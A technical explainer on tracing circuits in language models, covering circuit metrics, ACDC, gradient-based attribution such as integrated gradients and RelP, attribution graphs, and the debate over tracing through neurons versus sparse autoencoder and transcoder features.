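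### Four measures of a circuit

Researchers also apply these interventions to whole groups of components, to test a proposed circuit. Arora and colleagues use two measures, both based on a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are":

faithfulness = (score with everything outside the circuit ablated − baseline) / (score of the full model − baseline)

completeness = (score with the circuit ablated − baseline) / (score of the full model − baseline)

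The baseline is the score with everything ablated. Suppose it is 0.5 and the full model scores 4.5. If the circuit alone scores 4.1, its faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.9, the circuit's completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test because a less complete circuit can match the full model's score more closely. GPT-2 small scored 3.56 on the names task, and the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found came within 0.46 of that. A simpler circuit, which left out several heads that the model uses, came within 0.1.

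Their own definition of completeness is stricter. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the two scores should stay close whichever heads they remove. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they tested a sample. The differences were small when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found a difference of 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's score. The circuit is incomplete by this standard, as they acknowledge.

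Yao and colleagues use two other measures, which also work for a single neuron:

necessity = (G − G with the component mean-ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the component patched) / (G − G on the other sentence)

For example, mean-ablating their agreement circuit reduced G from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78 percent. Patching it from the other sentence reduced G to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 percent. They chose sufficiency over faithfulness because everything "outside" a single component is hard to define.

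| Measure | What it tests | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Can the circuit produce the behaviour without the rest of the model? | 1 |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour remains without the circuit? | 0 |
| Necessity | How much of the preference disappears without the component's information? | 100% |
| Sufficiency | Can changing this component alone switch the model to the other answer? | 100% |

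All four scores depend on the replacement values and the prompts, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

### The cost of testing every pair

In a single run, a researcher can change one neuron and record the effect on every later neuron. Measuring how much each of those connections matters to the output takes a separate run per connection, because the researcher has to patch each one alone. Testing every connection among N neurons therefore takes on the order of N² runs.

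Yao and colleagues report that one test of necessity or sufficiency on their evaluation sentences takes one or two seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, testing the roughly 8 billion neuron pairs in pythia-1b would take about 250 to 500 years, even at a single token position.

One solution is to trace connections between larger parts of the model. Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into attention heads and whole MLP layers, which left about 32,000 connections instead of more than 600 million pairs of neurons. They automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces incoming connections one at a time with their values from a different prompt and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. ACDC permanently removes the connection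 if the increase is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise keeps it.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. In one case, the order in which it tested the connections affected the result. It also did poorly on two tiny transformers built to run known programs when the replacement values came from other prompts, though it recovered one of those circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros. Because ACDC treated each MLP layer of GPT-2 small as a single component, the 68 connections it found don't show which of the 3,072 neurons in a layer were involved.

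## How are thousands of neurons traced at once?

Testing every pair of neurons in pythia-1b by intervention would take centuries, so researchers who want to trace many neurons estimate their effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. If raising a neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "Austin" by 0.03, the gradient of that logit with respect to the neuron is 3. The simplest estimate of what the neuron contributed is

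attribution = activation × gradient

If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 3, the attribution is 6. The logit would fall by 6 if the activation dropped to zero and the gradient stayed at 3.

### One backward pass

Gradients are cheap because the calculation for later layers also serves the earlier ones. Take the three-neuron network again, with A = 2, B = ReLU(A − 1) = 1 and T = ReLU(A + 3B − 1) = 4, and work backwards from T:

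1. T's input is above zero, so T changes by as much as its input does.
2. B enters that input with a weight of 3, so the gradient of T with respect to B is 3.
3. A enters it with a weight of 1. A also changes B at a rate of 1, and B changes T at a rate of 3. The gradient of T with respect to A is therefore 1 + 1 × 3 = 4.

Step 3 reuses the result of step 2. A backward pass through a language model likewise reuses each layer's result as it moves from the output to the first layer, and it gives the gradient of one output with respect to every neuron at every token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so for a prompt of ten tokens, a single pass gives gradients for about 4.6 million activations.

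In the small network, B's attribution is 1 × 3 = 3, which is correct because setting B to 0 lowers T from 4 to 1. A's attribution is 2 × 4 = 8, but setting A to 0 lowers T by only 4. The gradient of 4 holds only while A is above 1. Below that, both ReLUs return 0 and changing A does not change T. The estimate extends the gradient at A = 2 down to A = 0, as if T could fall to −4.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

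Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, avoids this error by averaging the gradient between a baseline and the actual value:

attribution = (activation − baseline) × average gradient between the two

As A rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the range and 4 over the second half. The average is 2, so A's attribution is 2 × 2 = 4, exactly its total effect. The average rate of change times the distance always equals the change, so the only error comes from approximating the average. With five evenly spaced values of A (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), three of the five gradients are 4, and the attribution is 4.8. Each value needs its own backward pass.

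The original method divides an output among the model's inputs. In 2018 Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended it to neurons inside the network as conductance, which Arora and colleagues consider arguably the most principled extension of this kind. Conductance moves the input from its baseline to its actual value in small steps. It multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, then adds up the products. In the small network, with A as the input, B stays at 0 until A reaches 1 and then rises to 1. During that rise the gradient of T with respect to B is 3, so B's conductance is 3.

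Several recent methods average the gradient over the whole path first, then multiply once by the neuron's total change. For B, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the path and 3 over the second, so this shortcut gives 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, half the right answer. The difference seems to matter less in real models. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that the two versions agree strongly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tasks for methods that find circuits.

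### Attribution patching

The baseline can also come from a second prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the result of an activation patching experiment without running it:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient on this prompt

The imagined plural detector from earlier had an activation of 0.2 at "key" and 3 at "keys", and patching it lowered the agreement gap G by 0.70. Suppose the gradient of G with respect to this neuron is −0.3 at "key". The estimated effect of patching is (3 − 0.2) × −0.3, a drop of 0.84. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this effect for every neuron in the model.

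These estimates can be almost useless for MLPs. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared them with real patching experiments in *RelP*, using 100 pairs of prompts from the "Mary and John" task. The correlation between estimated and measured effects for the outputs of whole MLP layers was 0.195 in GPT-2 small and 0.006 in GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.979 for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The researchers attribute the poor MLP estimates to noisy gradients, which get worse in deep networks, and to nonlinear steps such as normalisation.

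### RelP

Their alternative, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula but changes the backward pass. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently and were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, RelP treats parts of the calculation as constants, frozen at the values they had on this prompt:

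| Step | What the model computes | What RelP does on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | stream / root mean square | Freezes the root mean square |
| SiLU | z × σ(z) | Freezes σ(z) |
| Attention | average of content, weighted by attention | Freezes the attention weights |
| Gated product | gate part × up reading | Halves both gradients |

To see why freezing helps, suppose a gate reading is −2. SiLU returns −0.24 for this reading and 0 for a reading of 0, so the true effect of the reading is −0.24. Ordinary attribution multiplies the reading by SiLU's gradient at −2, which is −0.09. The result is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. With σ(−2) frozen at 0.12, the attribution is −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, which matches the true effect.

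Normalisation causes a bigger problem. Doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so ordinary gradients always give the stream a total attribution of zero. In the earlier example, the stream (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so a downstream neuron that reads only the first number receives 1 / 5 = 0.2. Ordinary gradients attribute 0.196 to the first number and −0.196 to the second, which add up to zero. RelP freezes the divisor at 5, so it attributes the full 0.2 to the first number and nothing to the second. However, this omits any influence the second number has through the divisor.

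The halving rule prevents double counting when a neuron multiplies two readings. Ignoring SiLU, suppose a gated neuron multiplies a gate reading g = 2 by an up reading u = 3 to get 6. The gradient is 3 for g and 2 for u, so multiplying each reading by its gradient gives both an attribution of 6. The total is 12, twice the neuron's activation, and the credit would double again at every other gated neuron along a pathway. Halving both gradients gives each reading 3, for a total of 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same split, but RelP needs only one pass. The even split is a convention, because removing either reading alone would reduce the activation to 0.

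### Conservation

Under these rules, the total credit is the same at every layer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automated system for tracing and describing circuits, states this as an equation. At any layer, multiplying every entry of the residual stream at every token by its gradient and adding up the results gives the logit.

The equation applies to the whole stream at one layer, and scores of neurons in different layers don't add up this way. In the small network, A scores 8 and B scores 3, but part of A's 8 is credit that passed through B.

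Some layers also add constants, called biases, which account for a share of the output. The small network has two, the −1 in the equation for B and the −1 in the equation for T. The first affects T through B, so its share is −1 × 3 = −3. The second's share is −1. Adding A's share of 8 gives 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, which is the value of T.

The scores add up, but A's score is still twice its effect. RelP can't correct this, because a ReLU with a positive input is already linear and freezing it changes nothing. Conservation therefore guarantees that the scores add up, but not that each score equals what an experiment would measure. Arora and colleagues' proof of conservation applies to layers without biases, such as those in Llama 3.1.

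### One pass against ten

RelP's estimates match the results of real patching experiments better than attribution patching's do. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a correlation of 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with attribution patching. The difference was smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, where the correlations were 0.622 and 0.471. These figures are for whole MLP layers, so they don't measure how accurate the scores are for single neurons.

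Arora and colleagues tested single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. With RelP's ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, even though it used ten backward passes to RelP's one.

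RelP's advantage is less clear for larger components. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the same researchers ranked connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1. They measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. RelP's average distance was 0.08, the same as for ordinary attribution patching, which also takes one backward pass. The better version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

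### Edges between neurons

A score for each neuron doesn't show which neurons influence which. For that, the later neuron takes the place of the output in the formula:

edge weight from A to B = A's activation × gradient of B with respect to A

For two gated neurons at the same position, with normalisation left aside, RelP's rules turn this into

edge weight = a × ½ × σ(g) × (u × gate virtual weight + g × up virtual weight)

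where a is A's activation and g and u are B's gate and up readings. The virtual weights are the same fixed products of read and write vectors as before, but the prompt now determines how much each one counts. If B is at a later token, the virtual weights through an attention head replace them, and the frozen attention weight scales the result.

The earlier example had a gate virtual weight of 2, an up virtual weight of −1 and an activation of 1 for A. The edge weights for its three cases are:

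| B's gate and up readings | B's activation | True effect of A on B | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
| −6 and 2 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

RelP is almost exact in the second row but far too low in the first, where A raises the gate reading by 2 and lowers the up reading by 1, and the two credits nearly cancel. Without A, the gate would be much less open, but RelP misses this because it is calculated at B's actual readings. An edge weight is a share of B's activation under a particular accounting rule, and the effect of removing A has to be measured separately.

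One backward pass from B gives the edge weights from every upstream neuron to B. Tracing a thousand neurons therefore takes at most a thousand passes, while testing every pair would take about 500,000 experiments.

### Direct effects and flow

A gradient normally includes the effects of all routes between two neurons. To isolate the direct effect, researchers block the gradient at the MLP neurons in between, an operation called a stop-gradient. In the small network, the unblocked gradient of T with respect to A is 4, which gives an edge weight of 8. A stop-gradient at B leaves only the direct route, so the gradient falls to 1 and the edge weight falls to 2, which is the direct effect.

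Edge weights into different neurons are hard to compare, because a large influence on B matters little if B has no influence on the output. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each one into a flow:

flow from A to B = (edge weight / B's activation) × B's attribution to the output

Suppose the output is T. The edge weight from A to B is 2, B's activation is 1 and B's attribution is 3, so the flow from A through B is (2 / 1) × 3 = 6. The flow along the direct edge from A to T is (2 / 4) × 4 = 2. The two flows add up to A's attribution of 8, so the flows divide a neuron's attribution among its paths to the output.

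Dividing by the activation also works for neurons with negative activations. In the second row of the table above, the edge weight is −1.9 and B's activation is −1.4. Their ratio is positive because A pushed B in the same direction as B's activation.

To test whether such edges are useful, Arora and colleagues started with the thousand highest-scoring neurons for the agreement task, which have up to 500,000 possible edges per example. They kept the edges with the largest flows, dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges, and measured the faithfulness of what remained. RelP with stop-gradients did best, ahead of RelP without stop-gradients and integrated gradients with ten steps. It reached more than 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe these as 10 percent of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20 percent of 500,000.

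As defined, the test ablates neurons rather than individual connections. It shows that the edge weights help select neurons, but is only indirect evidence that any particular edge is real. A hundred thousand edges are also far too many for a person to read.

Tracing at this level of detail is now fast enough for large sets of prompts. *ADAG* keeps only neurons whose attribution exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5 percent of the sum of the five highest logits, and then calculates the edges between them. On four GPUs, it traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 addition problems in about six hours, or roughly two seconds each. It also works on Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large.

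### Learning the ranking

RelP calculates every score from the model's state on an unmodified prompt. Matryoshka attribution, which appeared in September 2026, learns the scores from interventions instead. It needs pairs of prompts with different answers, and every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
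2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's activation with its value from the second prompt. A component with a weight of 0.7 keeps 70 percent of its own activation.
4. Use a backward pass to adjust the scores so that the model will favour the first prompt's answer more strongly.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. The components rank in the same order for every k, so the best circuit of one size always contains the best circuit of any smaller size.

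The method is closely related to gradient attribution. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that, with the simplest training rule, the scores after one step are on average a version of integrated gradients. Further training accounts for interactions between components, because each component's score then depends on how useful it is when many others are partly patched.

They tested it on single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, training for 5,000 steps on each. Their main measure averages a circuit's faithfulness over many circuit sizes. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.25. Over the eight tasks, Matryoshka attribution averages 6.2 and integrated gradients averages 1.5.

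A score of 6.2 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Training rewards this, so neurons that work against the answer rank at the bottom, even if they have a large effect in the full model. This makes the ranking good evidence about which neurons drive an answer, but weaker evidence about how the model balances them against other neurons. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness above 1 distorts the average. On a second measure, which counts how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits, the method scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

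Matryoshka attribution gives one ranking for a whole task, so it can't explain a single prompt. It has also ranked connections only between larger components, such as heads and MLP layers. For both reasons, it doesn't replace edge weights between neurons.

### Why a head attended where it did

The main limitation of a RelP trace is that it freezes attention. Credit passes through a head only via the content the head carried, so a neuron that affected the answer by influencing where the head attended gets no credit for that effect.

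In the two-head "Mr Smith" mechanism, for example, a trace from the answer leads back through the second head to the content at "Smith". It assigns no credit to the first head for marking that position, although the second head would not have attended to "Smith" without the mark. The trace would also omit a neuron that helped form the mark.

Much of the credit that passes through attention also ends up on an uninformative token. *ADAG* divided the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct among the tokens of the text. In later layers, most of the credit went to a marker at the beginning that is the same for every text, probably because many heads attend to it by default. *ADAG* leaves this marker out of its descriptions.

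The most obvious remedy is to stop freezing attention and let gradients pass through the queries and keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran their own experiments this way, so their high correlations don't validate the frozen version that Arora and colleagues use for neurons. But unfreezing attention breaks conservation, and ordinary gradients are unreliable when a head attends almost entirely to one token.

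Suppose a head weighs two tokens with attention scores of 4.6 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.99, and lowering its score to 0 would reduce that weight to 0.5, a change of 0.49. But the gradient is only about 0.01, because the weight is already close to its maximum, and multiplying the gradient by 4.6 gives an estimate of 0.05. GIM, from Edin and colleagues, calculates this gradient as if the scores were half as large, which raises the estimate to 0.19. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), keeps the ordinary gradient here but applies the halving rule to the product of query and key and to the product of attention weight and content.

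*Matryoshka Attribution* compares these methods at ranking attention heads and whole MLP layers, using the same average of faithfulness over circuit sizes:

| Method | How credit passes through attention weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | It doesn't | 0.72 |
| RelP with attention unfrozen | Ordinary gradients | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | Ordinary gradients, averaged | 1.30 |
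| GIM | Softened gradients, with halved products | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | Ordinary gradients, with halved products | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | Learned scores | 2.06 |

AttnLRP differs from RelP mainly in its treatment of attention, so the rise from 0.72 to 1.32 is good evidence that freezing attention makes the method miss components that matter. RelP also does worse here than integrated gradients with ten steps, the reverse of the result for single neurons on agreement sentences. The comparison for single neurons doesn't include RelP, so it's unclear how much the same change would improve a neuron trace.

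These methods assign credit to whatever influenced a head's attention, but they don't show which parts of the query matched which parts of the key. Each pair of neurons, one helping to form the query and the other the key, makes a joint contribution to the attention score. With a thousand neurons on each side, a single score involves up to a million pairs.

Kamath and colleagues took up this problem for learned features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Another approach is to build a replacement model, which substitutes parts that are easier to trace for those of the original model. Earlier replacement models covered only the MLPs. In *Bridging the Attention Gap* (2026), Shu and colleagues proposed complete replacement models that also cover attention. The problem was still open for neurons when *ADAG* appeared in April 2026, and *ADAG* lists attributing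 attention scores to MLP neurons as future work.

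## Should pathways be traced through neurons or through learned features?

An edge weight shows how much one neuron contributed to another, but that explains little if nobody can tell what either neuron represents. By 2023 many researchers had concluded that neurons in language models were too hard to interpret, and they began tracing pathways through learned features instead. Since late 2025 several groups have argued for going back to neurons.

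### The case against neurons

Much of the case for using features instead of neurons came from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons out of 14 for how interpretable they seemed, and the median neuron got 0. Cammarata explains that a 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

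Automated descriptions were also poor. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1.7 percent counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap list further reasons for the move away from neurons: explanations changed with the dataset, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread across many neurons.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how widely models spread information among neurons and found mixed evidence. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron carries the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many properties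 through combinations of neurons, but middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for more abstract properties.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns a vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

features = ReLU(encoder × (vector − offset) + bias)

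rebuilt vector = decoder × features + offset

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and feature activity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it represents.

The three overlapping directions from earlier, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this can undo superposition. A signal of 1 along the first direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so only the first feature is active, and the SAE rebuilds the vector exactly. If the first two directions each carry a signal of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct two features are active, but the rebuilt vector is half the length it should be. An SAE can therefore recover more concepts than there are dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

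*Towards monosemanticity* decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues then used SAE features as the nodes of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the same team also built a pipeline that found thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance.

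### Transcoders

An SAE describes one vector at a time, so it doesn't show how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, again through a long list of features, most of which are zero on any token. In effect, these features are the hidden units of a much wider imitation of the MLP, and each feature's encoder and decoder vectors correspond to a neuron's read and write vectors.

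Transcoder features have one clear advantage over gated neurons. A feature's input is a single linear projection of the residual stream, and the contributions of earlier features to it add up. A gated neuron multiplies two such projections, so RelP, the gradient method described earlier, has to use a convention to divide credit between them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer L,

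predicted MLP output = sum, over all layers up to L, of (decoder from that layer to L × that layer's feature activations)

Suppose a model maintains a concept through ten layers, with some neurons in each layer adding it to the residual stream again. Ordinary transcoders would show a chain of ten similar features, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single feature that writes to all ten layers. This makes the circuit diagram much simpler, but it can also hide steps the model takes.

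The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its largest CLT. This replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

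### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's answers by itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors.
2. At every layer and token, subtract the CLT's predicted MLP output from the real one. Add the difference back to the replacement model as a constant, called an error node.
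3. Freeze the attention weights and divisors at their saved values. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate an edge from each active feature to each later one. Its weight is the source's activation times the virtual weight between them, added up over every route through the stream and the frozen attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

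For example, suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2.5, 1.2). The error node is the difference, (0.5, −0.2). A later feature with the encoder vector (2, 1) gets 6.2 from the prediction and 0.8 from the error, which add up to the 7 it would get from the real output. But the error node has no incoming edges, so 0.8 of the 7 can't be traced any further back.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote that word's first letter in the right place, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph doesn't show because the attention weights are frozen.

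Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, although only about a hundred features are active at each token. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the pruned graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The corrected model matches the original's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. To test the graph, the researchers changed features' activity in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

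### What learned features leave out

Error nodes make the arithmetic exact, but a large error node means that much of the computation is unexplained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) expressed the size of SAE errors as lost training compute. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing circuits requires SAEs in several layers, which could worsen predictions further. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion to compute is hard to make precise. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

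A second problem is that the features depend on the training setup. A small SAE might have one feature for Texas where a larger one has separate features for Texan cities and Texan politics. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of nodes in a circuit depends partly on the chosen dictionary size.

In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a given letter but failed on particular words. The penalty on activity can explain these failures. Suppose the word "short" has a component of 1 in each of two perpendicular directions, "starts with S" and "short". Representing the word with one feature for each direction would take a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs only about 1.4,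 so training favours the single feature, and "starts with S" is inactive on "short". A trace of how the model spells "short" could omit the general letter feature, even if the model uses that direction.

Learned features also take a lot of compute to train before any circuit can be traced. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it worthwhile because the resulting circuits are simpler. Anyone who wants to follow a circuit as a model learns must retrain the features repeatedly, because the model keeps changing. Ameisen and colleagues add that their method would also work with single-layer transcoders or with the model's own neurons.

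### The wrong neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers had underestimated neurons because they compared learned features with the wrong thing. In earlier comparisons, the "neurons" were the entries of an MLP's output vector rather than its hidden units. To compare the alternatives, they used the agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* on Llama 3.1 8B. It has four kinds of sentence:

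| Sentence so far | Correct verb | Noun that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | parents |
| The athlete that the managers | like | managers |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | athlete |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | secretaries |

With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. A neuron in this model writes a vector with 4,096 entries, and usually few of them are zero. A circuit of hidden activations can include that neuron as a single node, while a circuit of MLP outputs needs a large share of the 4,096 entries to capture the same contribution. Each entry also contains contributions from thousands of other neurons.

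Arora and colleagues suggest a more basic reason, that hidden activations form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives their individual coordinates a special role. By contrast, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it would not change the model's outputs, leaving aside the gains in normalisation. Nothing therefore encourages a concept to line up with, say, entry 17 of the stream.

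Hidden units are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, two ReLU units with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become about (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Training can therefore use the individual units, although this doesn't guarantee that each one will represent something a person recognises.

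With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. RelP closed this gap, producing the circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes. It improved the SAE circuits slightly or not at all. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose circuits without matched pairs of sentences, which matters because real prompts rarely come in pairs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

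This is strong evidence that neurons can form circuits as small as SAE features can, at least for agreement. It doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to describe, because faithfulness doesn't depend on what they mean. The comparison also used single-layer SAEs rather than CLTs, which were designed partly to make circuits shorter. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the same tracing algorithm with neurons in place of CLT features. Ameisen and colleagues reported only a cruder baseline that zeroes neurons below an activation threshold.

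*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines what transcoders add to a model's existing neurons by looking for features that are "neurons in disguise", meaning that their encoder and decoder vectors align with those of a single neuron and their activations track that neuron's. Across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these made up nearly half of the active features in late layers. They also accounted for most of the learned alignment between the transcoders and the underlying MLPs. So in late layers, neuron traces and feature traces often use the same units under different names. The remaining features could be real combinations of neurons or products of the transcoder's training, and counting matches can't distinguish these.

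### How many neurons matter on each token

Agreement is a narrow task, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons a model needs for text in general. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

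Ablating the weak activations together was the right test because small contributions can add up. If 3,776 neurons each added 0.01 in the same direction, their total would be about 38, which could outweigh a single neuron contributing 5. The small rise in loss suggests that these combined effects aren't very important on typical text. If only a few percent of the neurons matter at each token, a trace can start from a much smaller set.

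The 7.8 percent figure excludes the model's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Goodfire left untouched. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept to about 18 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

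The reply then applied this limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no experts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families:

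| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits for agreement, because that experiment kept the other neurons at their average activations and the circuit only had to separate two forms of a verb. Here the other neurons are set to zero, and the model has to predict whatever comes next. For tracing pathways, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. A complete account of how a large model processes one token of ordinary text would still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

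Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs also applies to Goodfire's result. Near the limit of what a model can predict, a small rise in loss, such as Goodfire's 2.9 percent, can correspond to a large amount of training. Both kinds of unit should be judged on the same scale, but the published comparisons so far don't do this.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) reports, using sparse probes, that neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as the router selects fewer experts. The reply to Goodfire suggests that much of this difference comes from each expert seeing a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, divided the tokens into groups of similar ones. This hardly matters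 for tracing a particular model, because an expert's neurons never run on tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But it does make experts weak evidence about neurons in general, although the reply doesn't repeat the check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

### What counts as one concept

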